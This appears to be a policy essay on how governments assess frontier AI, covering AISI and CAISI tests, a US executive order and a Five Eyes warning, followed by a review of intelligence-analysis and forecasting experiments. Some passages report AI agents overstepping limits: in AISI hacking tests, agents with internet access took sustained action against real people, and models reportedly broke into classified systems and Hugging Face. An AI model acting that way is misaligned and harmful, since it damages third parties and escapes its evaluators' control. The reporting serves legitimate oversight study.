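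Even a fully independent reviewer would have trouble, because there is no agreed way to measure the risk that people lose control of AI. A financial auditor can apply established rules. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written before the November study, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they do not make standardised claims that anyone could clearly verify or refute. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. Private reviews can improve a particular company's judgement, but everyone else learns little from them.

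Anthropic has withheld the unredacted study from Britain's parliament as well as from competitors. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked the company for it in November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that sharing it could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

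Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His proposal would address the concern about competitors, as long as nothing leaked. The committee would still need expert help, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

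## How governments have assessed AI and where they were surprised

When Byrne's committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted findings, it wanted evidence that no company had filtered, which governments often lack when they assess leading models. Governments have tried to get such evidence by testing models themselves, commissioning a scientific review and giving intelligence agencies a larger role. AI has still surprised officials several times since the start of 2025. Sometimes they lacked information, sometimes they misread it, and sometimes they understood it but responded slowly.

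### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 and tested more than 30 leading models in its first two years. It shared the results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It first reported the trends publicly in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now publishes individual findings several times a month.

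The Institute can test models before release only if companies agree, and they can withdraw their agreement. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let the Institute test its new models. Anthropic had now declined twice in a month. The Institute published a study of GPT-6 Astra three days later, but testers need no special access once a model is on public sale.

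For several weeks before that, the Institute had also stopped its own riskiest hacking tests. In one test, it had given AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), staff reported the incident in August, then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how they designed them. They could resume most testing by 1 October. Cutting agents off from the internet makes a test safer, but evaluators then learn less about what the agents could do with access.

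In July 2026 AISI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI has also found that allowing agents more computing power changes both how well the best models score and how fast they appear to improve. Two governments that allow different amounts of computing power could therefore test the same models competently and report different rates of progress.

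The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has published reports on individual Chinese models as they come out, including Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI can often run these models itself because their developers publish the weights, but it needs help from American developers to test their models with safeguards switched off.

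In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model about eight months behind the best American ones. The developer's own figures implied a lag of about two months. Some of CAISI's results show where the difference came from:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
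| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek had left the last three tests out of its report. Its model was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on those tests and close or ahead on the others. PortBench is also private, so no developer could have trained on its questions. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag still depends on a decision to give five fields equal weight. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. This means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of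 the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

UK AISI and CAISI also work together. A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the simulated network that Mythos Preview had taken over in April, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of writing exploits, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

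The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so these figures measure what the models can do unrestrained. That is appropriate for judging which country's developers are ahead. But an attacker would normally face those safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap between what an attacker could get from the American models and from Kimi K3 is therefore probably smaller than the gap in ability. One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence of reliability, because the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

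### Intelligence agencies and the US executive order

Intelligence agencies can draw on secret sources, but they publish little about AI, follow no regular schedule, and rarely give numbers. Senator Warner's second-hand account of Mythos Preview breaking into classified systems is among the most specific public information available.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a formal role in assessing models. It gave several departments and agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

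This process is voluntary and does not require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. Developers may ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", a group they choose together with the government. This limited release could come well before the public one. President Trump stated in the order that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing.

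Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the order was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. The administration had thus settled on a voluntary approach by late May, yet within about two weeks of signing the order it used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggested that American developers might now hesitate to show off their most capable systems, fearing further intervention. If so, the export controls could leave the government with less information for its next assessment.

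Secrecy protects the tests from contamination and keeps useful information from criminals, but outsiders cannot tell whether a classified test has become saturated or whether the testers drew out a model's full capabilities. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so how much these groups can check depends largely on how often officials share them.

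### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. It summarises existing research and does not test models, so its writers have mostly the same access as any other researcher.

According to the International AI Safety Report, a team of more than 30 people led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the February 2026 edition, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations then commented on a full draft, along with senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept and made no policy recommendations. AISI staff helped run the project.

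This process gives officials from rival countries a common account of the evidence. China, India and Britain are listed among the countries that nominated panel members. The United States is not on the list, which may be incomplete, but many Americans wrote or reviewed parts of the text. Wide review probably also catches mistakes that a small team would miss.

The International AI Safety Report takes time to produce, and its first two editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The second found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, meaning it could complete tasks that take a person that long about 80% of the time. If "reliably" in the report also means roughly 80% of the time,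 a minister still relying on the February figure in May would have been using one about six times too low.

The team tries to keep up by issuing shorter updates between editions, such as the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* on safeguards and risk management (Bengio, 2025). These updates help with the evidence dilemma only if readers notice them and reconsider what they concluded from the main report.

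### DeepSeek and the assumption about chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival the best American ones. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, the release shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers.

The United States had restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Outside observers assumed that better AI always required more advanced hardware, so they underestimated what Chinese developers could do without it. Those developers tailored their software to the specific chips they had, a technique engineers had known for decades but used less as computing power became cheap and plentiful.

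A developer's usable computing power is roughly its hardware multiplied by how efficiently it uses that hardware. A company that has a quarter of its rival's hardware but uses it three times as efficiently has three-quarters of the rival's usable computing power. An analyst who counted only chips would estimate one-quarter.

Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that enough information was available. Academic papers, patents and commercial activity showed what Chinese researchers were doing as they did it. Officials missed this because they were not in frequent contact with the university and industry researchers who knew more. The assumption about chips also made it easy to misread the information that did reach them. Israeli analysts had made a similar mistake in 1973, when they assumed Egypt would not attack without long-range aircraft.

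This explanation is plausible, though public signs always look clearer in hindsight. A fairer test would be how many AI researchers predicted, before January 2025, that a Chinese company would release a model as good as R1, since people who were not surprised by an event had not always forecast it.

The shock may also have been overstated, and officials who had underestimated DeepSeek before R1 could easily have overcorrected. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models: "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI's results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro show how a developer's choice of tests can make a model look several months more advanced than it is.

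The chip restrictions may also have mattered more than the shock suggested. If American developers adopt the same efficient software, a company with a quarter of their hardware will again have a quarter of their usable computing power. Some Chinese progress may have depended on American models. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. A company that trains its models this way can stay close behind the leading developers but would find it harder to overtake them.

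None of this supports the original assumption that China could not produce competitive AI. CAISI's later tests do not show how close R1 was to the best American models in January 2025, and Lutnick was promoting American technology as well as describing a result. Even an eight-month lag is short for a government. With that lag, Chinese models would match the best American models of April 2026 by December 2026.

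### A shorter lag and a wider gap

By June 2026, the same kind of surprise seemed to have happened again. Officials told Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had got closer to the leading American models faster than intelligence agencies had expected. Axios cited GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a general leaderboard at about a fifth of the cost.

GLM-5.2 was much further behind in hacking, the ability that most worried the agencies. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Japanese example, Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra, is even weaker evidence of a rival catching up, because it switches between other companies' publicly available models and its performance therefore depends partly on American work. But it suggests that restricting one model may achieve little if people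 can combine several others.

Officials also need to be careful with lags measured in months. When progress speeds up, a follower can be fewer months behind and still have fallen further behind in ability. AISI's ranges for open-weight models have midpoints of 8 months for most of 2025 and 5.5 months for 2026. Suppose that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every seven months in the earlier period and every three and a half months in the later one:

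| Period | Lag | Doubling time | Leader's task length compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 8 months | 7 months | 2.2 times |
| Later | 5.5 months | 3.5 months | 3.0 times |

The doubling times are illustrative, but they show why two officials could look at the same models and disagree about whether America's lead was shrinking. Someone defending a hospital's computers should care most about the lag, because it indicates how soon anyone will be able to download a model with a given hacking ability. A military planner comparing two countries' best systems should care more about the difference in ability.

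### The EU's date of 2050

The EU's long budget cycle kept an assumption about AI in place for years. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) quotes a 2025 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

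The budget runs from 2021 to 2027, and 2050 was a reasonable guess when governments negotiated it. As late as 2022, the median AI researcher surveyed by Grace and colleagues did not expect machines to outperform people at every task until 2060. That is a harder milestone than approaching human reasoning, but the survey does not suggest that the EU was ignoring expert opinion.

At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, the length of task that AI models can complete would double about 12 times over the seven-year budget, a roughly 5,000-fold increase. The researchers' median date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which gave the EU a public reason to revisit its assumption with four years of the budget left. If the EU did not do so, it failed first to interpret public information correctly and then to respond to it.

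But one remark in a speech is weak evidence of how officials planned. It does not show that any spending depended on the date, or that the EU would have spent differently if it had expected faster progress. Negele and colleagues provide broader evidence that Europe was unprepared. They found that European institutions had limited awareness of progress at the leading companies, and that Europe hosted only about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

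Von der Leyen's new date may have been an overcorrection. Negele and colleagues themselves thought AI could plausibly match people at most economically useful mental work between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. By the end of 2026 AI had solved famous mathematical problems, but none of the six models that Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The phrase "approach human reasoning" is so loose that people could use those facts to argue that AI had done so or that it had not. A planner would have learned more from estimates of how likely AI was to have a specific ability in each of several years.

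### The Five Eyes warning

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies jointly warned business leaders that they expected leading AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026).

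In their statement, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies did not name a model, cite any evidence, give a probability or specify what would happen within months. *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the agencies had said models capable of serious harm were "months away" from public availability, but the statement contains no such forecast. The Australian Signals Directorate's short summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), emphasises the full text's more modest claim that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months.

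The modest claim is well supported. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The larger claim is hard to judge because it can be read in two ways. If the agencies meant that AI would soon break into real organisations by itself, they were right within weeks, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. If they meant that models with exceptional hacking ability would arrive, they were late, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 11 weeks before they made the claim.

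A forecast without a defined event can't help a company board decide when to worry more or when to stop worrying. Still, there are good reasons to keep a public warning simple. The agencies were trying to get boards to act, and a table of probabilities might have been less persuasive. They may also have had evidence they could not reveal. Officials told Axios that the urgency was partly due to the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models, which the agencies' statement had not mentioned.

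The agencies recommended limiting access to systems, installing updates faster, replacing unsupported software, checking who can log in and rehearsing for a breach. They acknowledged that these steps were not new. They also urged companies to use AI for defence, but the US order against Anthropic's newest models had already left companies in all five countries without some of the best tools.

Two months later, interior and security ministers from the five countries met in Sydney. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They discussed which characteristics of a model might justify extra government scrutiny, and compared lessons from exercises in which officials had rehearsed an AI emergency. They published no list of those characteristics, no threshold and no deadline.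 The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give AISI their new models came a month later.

The agencies thus had enough information to recognise the danger, and their general interpretation was sound, though loosely worded. The response was slower than the recognition. Faster patching was one of their main recommendations, but in early November only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had a known fix. The warning may have sped up work not counted in this figure, particularly inside companies, but the ministers' meeting produced little that outsiders could check.

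### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said that each had made its discovery separately and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

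Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the US had briefed Britain's NCSC. The NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but it too saw no immediate threat.

Here governments received the information before the public did, which is better than what happened with DeepSeek, but this happened because two companies chose to pass it on. While the details remain secret, outsiders cannot judge whether officials interpreted the information correctly. The NCSC's confirmation is strong support if its own mathematicians checked the work, but weaker if they relied mainly on the American briefing.

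Governments had long expected somebody to break today's encryption, but mostly by building a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster. In May, Langan Riekhof and Lin had used a quantum computer breaking encryption as their example of a surprise that agencies should rehearse, since many people thought it would happen eventually. The weaknesses that AI found came from mathematics instead. Anthropic and OpenAI said that these weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, so preparing for quantum computers also helps protect against what AI found.

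Those preparations cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied, because changing a network's encryption does not affect the copies. Langan Riekhof and Lin warned that agencies should plan for the exposure of past secrets as well as present ones.

It is too early to say whether the response will be fast enough. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, but large public bodies may well take longer. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could. If open-weight models trail in this kind of mathematics by the same four to seven months as in hacking, attackers could have capable tools before many organisations have finished switching. The lag may differ, however, because AISI measured it on hacking tasks and counted from a model's release, whereas the two companies' models were still unreleased.

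### The missing overestimates

Most of these surprises came from underestimating AI. There seems to be no well-documented case where a government forecast that AI would have a particular ability by a particular date and clearly expected too much, but this doesn't show that governments never overestimate AI.

In September 2023, O'Shaughnessy argued in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that leaders were taking speculative claims too seriously. He noted that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had spoken of a threat from superintelligent AI, and that the subject had come up in Congress and at the UN Security Council. He wrote that such fears assumed more data and computing power would keep producing better models, although good data might run out and costs might become too high.

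Progress since then has weakened that technical argument, but O'Shaughnessy also made a policy argument that does not depend on it. Attention is limited, so officials who concentrate on a hypothetical future system may neglect privacy, unreliable products and lost jobs. Licensing rules meant for such a system could also shut out small developers. He gave reasons to think leaders were overestimating the danger, but he did not document a failed forecast, because the leaders he quoted had not made one.

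Official overestimates of AI are hard to find, probably because warnings are often too vague to be proved wrong. A minister might say, for example, that AI "could" become dangerous without saying when. The record would look more balanced if governments published forecasts with dates and reviewed the ones that didn't come true in time.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models is a possible example, if the experts who opposed it were right that the models were not uniquely good at finding flaws. The Kimi K3 results a month later partly support the government. The best American models gained full control of their targets in about half of the exploit-writing tasks, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did so in none. An adversary who had to rely on Kimi K3 would therefore have been considerably less able to write exploits. But the test gave each model a known flaw to exploit, so it does not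 show how much less able the adversary would have been to find new flaws, which was the experts' concern.

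## Experiments on methods for reducing errors of judgement

Well-known remedies for the errors in the earlier cases include listing assumptions, comparing rival explanations, appointing someone to disagree, and averaging many people's forecasts. After the Iraq failure, the US Congress required intelligence agencies to use some of these methods, mainly because they sounded sensible. Researchers have since tested several of them. One of the most widely taught methods did no better than letting analysts work as they liked, but simple arithmetic on the same analysts' answers cut their errors by more than half.

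### Listing assumptions

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures that analysts use to expose and check their own reasoning. Of these, the key assumptions check most directly targets fixed assumptions. In the version taught by the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, analysts write down their current judgement where everyone can see it, then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. They ask why each premise must be true and whether it would hold in all conditions. Finally, they keep only the premises the judgement needs and note what information would show each one to be false.

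*Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide to the method, gives the example of the sniper who shot people around Washington in 2002. Investigators first looked for a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. A credible witness had reported the van, but there were more than 70,000 white vans in the Washington suburbs. The sniper was a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet. Listing the assumptions would have shown the police how little evidence they had for ruling out other people and other cars, though it would not have told them who the sniper was or what he drove.

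Analysts also ask whether an assumption might have been true in the past but is less true now. That was the right question for Aman in 1973, when its belief about Egypt and long-range aircraft was a year out of date. But analysts who are sure of an assumption can answer that it still holds, and the method has no step to prevent this.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the check makes judgements more accurate. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) reviewed the evidence on all such techniques. They found that no agency they spoke to routinely measured how the techniques affected its work, and that the few relevant studies were old and had conflicting results. In one pair of experiments with military analysts, structured testing of hypotheses made the analysts'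 judgements much more accurate in the first experiment but had little effect in the second. In two other experiments, writing scenarios made people's predictions worse.

They also read 29 long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014. Only six clearly used a structured technique, and one of these was built on a key assumptions check. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, set out the evidence for and against each, and looked for signs that any of them no longer held. Across this and two other samples, assessments that used a technique usually covered a wider range of outcomes, while the rest tended to be based on the assumption that current trends would continue.

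This is mildly encouraging, but the reviewers judged the quality of the papers, not whether their conclusions turned out to be correct. The analysts also chose when to use a technique. Those who had more time, or whose subject obviously had several possible outcomes, may have been more likely to use one and would have written broader papers anyway.

AI can do some of the work of listing assumptions. *Key Assumptions Check* describes how Scott Roberts had GPT-4 search a report on North Korean IT workers for assumptions, one section at a time. GPT-4 found about 30, of varying quality, but often flagged something as an assumption when the evidence for it was elsewhere in the report. A model that can read the whole report at once should make fewer of these mistakes, though someone still has to decide which assumptions matter.

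### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is meant to stop analysts from favouring the explanation they already believe. Analysts list all the possible hypotheses and relevant evidence, then draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. In each cell they rate how well the evidence fits the hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). They remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well. Then they add up only the negative ratings and choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Finally, they check how far the result depends on a few pieces of evidence, report the result, and list future events that would change it.

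Adding up only the negative ratings throws away information. Suppose four pieces of evidence fit hypothesis A very well and one conflicts with it strongly, so its ratings are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 0, 0 and −1. ACH puts B ahead, because −1 is better than −2. But if each of the first four items is four times as likely under A as under B, and the last is four times as likely under B, the evidence as a whole favours A by

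4⁴ ÷ 4 = 64 to 1

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts during a training course. The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it. The other half worked however they liked and had the training afterwards.

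The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each, such as speaking a certain language. From these figures, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities (assuming the characteristics are independent):

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
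| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Dividing each correct probability by the tribe's share of the population isolates the evidence from the characteristics. By that evidence alone, Acanda and Conda are about equally likely, at roughly a third each. Conda is far more likely overall because it has a larger share of the population, but Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has no step for using population shares.

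| | Used ACH | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on a few items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

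(The last column has smaller totals where the researchers could not score everyone.) ACH made analysts more thorough but no more accurate. Most did not follow it fully. Only five of the 25 counted just the evidence against each hypothesis, as they had been trained to do, while 19 counted evidence for and against, which is more sensible.

A 2018 companion analysis of the same experiment used the probabilities analysts gave for each of the four tribes. These should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% among ACH users and 154% among the others. ACH users' probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH users were much better at rating how useful each piece of evidence was, but those who did this well were no more accurate than those who did it badly.

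Both publications draw on the same 50 people, so they count as one test, which was too small to rule out a useful benefit from ACH. ACH users chose the most likely tribe 36% of the time, compared with 33% for the other participants, but ACH's true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of 24 percentage points to an improvement of 29.

The task may also have been unfair to ACH because the analysts were given all four hypotheses, and in real cases the hard part is often thinking of the right one. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are messier, with missing and deceptive evidence, and they see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should work on those. That is a fair reply about weighing evidence, but it doesn't settle whether ACH would help someone think of a possibility they had overlooked, such as a limited Egyptian attack.

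### Standards and probability words

The US directive on analytic standards (ICD 203) regulates the written report more than the thinking behind it. Analysts must separate assumptions from judgements, consider alternatives, and explain whether a judgement has changed since the last report. The last requirement could expose a fixed assumption if an analyst has to justify repeating the same judgement year after year.

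Agencies can show that their reports follow the standards more closely than they used to. Riehle quotes a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency who described steady improvement in 2010. But agencies usually leave accuracy out of the grading, so higher grades don't show that the judgements got better. Riehle also cites Marcoci and colleagues, who found that graders can differ widely, and van Gelder, who warns that tired graders may just tick boxes.

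Britain has its own scale for probability words, with gaps between the ranges so that small differences of opinion matter less.

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
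| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The NCSC judged fully automated attacks by 2027 "unlikely", which on the British scale meant a chance of about 30%. A company board that read "unlikely" as "this won't happen" would have ignored that risk.

People often interpret the same expression of probability differently. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the scale of probability terms used in United Nations climate reports. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the scientists intended, even when they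 could look up the official ranges. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced these misreadings.

When readers misunderstand a probability word, the loss of accuracy can be large compared with what analysts gain from better methods. If the right probability is 90% and a reader understands 70%, the reader's expected Brier score is worse by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. By comparison, the Canadian analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, Dhami, Mandel and colleagues judged the agencies' reliance on probability words ineffective and recommended trying numbers wherever feasible.

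### Assigned and genuine dissent

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a group's view. The term comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 appointed someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared devil's advocates with people who really disagree. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes a first experiment in which groups of four discussed how much compensation an injured person should get. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, which let the researchers script everything a participant read from the others. Every participant favoured a low sum. In some groups, one of the others argued for a high sum. Participants were told either that this was the person's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to argue for it, but the arguments were the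 same in both cases.

Participants who thought the disagreement was genuine then considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their existing view, the opposite of what the method is meant to achieve.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether the effect of a devil's advocate depends on the group knowing that person's real opinion. Groups discussed a management problem and then suggested solutions. Some had a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, some had one known to disagree with the assigned position, and some had one known to agree with it. None of the three significantly improved the number or quality of solutions. Participants came up with more and better solutions only when someone disagreed without being asked to.

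The person in that last group was also working for the researchers and typing from a script. The words were the same in every case, so the benefit came from what participants believed about the dissenter. Asking someone to argue for an opinion they already held was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people see no point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a part. A manager who formally invites the office sceptic to object may therefore make the objections easier to ignore.

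These experiments measured what people thought about and how many ideas they had, but more ideas need not lead to a better decision. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) measured decisions directly. They asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates, and divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups that initially agreed on a wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that initially disagreed chose the best candidate significantly more often, even when no member had preferred that candidate at the start, mostly because they discussed the candidates more intensively.

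A devil's advocate may still help some groups. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers, and found that genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their view. But *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examined how groups keep putting money into a failing choice, and found that groups did this less when their members disagreed from the start and they also had a devil's advocate. If that result is general, a devil's advocate helps people voice a disagreement they already have, but does little for a group in which everyone agrees.

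After the 1973 war, Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, set up a small permanent department to challenge its own analysts. It is often known by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra* (roughly, "the opposite seems true"). Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's research division, wrote in 2007 that experienced officers staffed the department and could send their papers straight to Aman's director and the country's main decision makers. This prevents middle managers from blocking an unwelcome paper, but readers still know that the writers are paid to disagree.

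No public count exists of how often the department was right or changed anyone's mind. It existed in October 2023 and did not prevent that surprise, but one failure is weak evidence about whether it prevented others.

### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasting researchers have much better evidence than this, because they ask questions with definite answers and score every forecaster. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that political experts in earlier research struggled to forecast better than simple statistical rules. After a National Academy of Sciences report urged US intelligence agencies to track their forecasts, the agencies' research funder, IARPA, held a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Research teams recruited volunteers to estimate the probabilities of events such as elections, wars and treaties, and most outcomes would be known within a year. The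 Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, won the tournament.

The project randomly assigned people to different conditions to measure the effect of each method. Some took a probability course that lasted less than an hour and included looking up how often similar events had happened before. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), the course improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four years. Someone who would have scored 0.20 without the course would have scored about 0.18 or 0.19. The gain is small, but few other ways of improving judgement take so little time.

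Other volunteers worked in online teams, where they shared information and questioned each other's reasoning. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. Each year the project put the most accurate 2% of volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. About 70% of them stayed in the top 2% the following year, whereas almost all would have dropped out if their success had been luck.

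Finally, the project pooled everyone's forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. It then made the result more extreme, for a reason that a small example makes clear. Suppose three people each start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that moves them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds:

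(7 ÷ 3)³ ≈ 12.7, or about 93%

If all three had read the same report, the right estimate would be 70%. In practice, people have some of their evidence in common, so the best estimate is somewhere in between, and the project used past questions to work out where. Using all its methods together, the project beat the tournament's official comparison group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to Tetlock and Gardner.

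Arithmetic also reduced the British analysts' errors in the tribe experiment. Many had given probabilities that added up to more than 100%. If someone says 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and taking 5 points off each brings it to 100%. Corrections like this cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts cut it further, to 9, and most of the gain from averaging came from adding the second and third person. Part of that gain did not depend on the analysts' knowledge. Averaging random numbers also reduced the error, because the averages drift towards 25% for each tribe, which is never very far from the right answer. But averaging the analysts' probabilities also helped to put the tribes in the right order, which averaging random numbers did not do.

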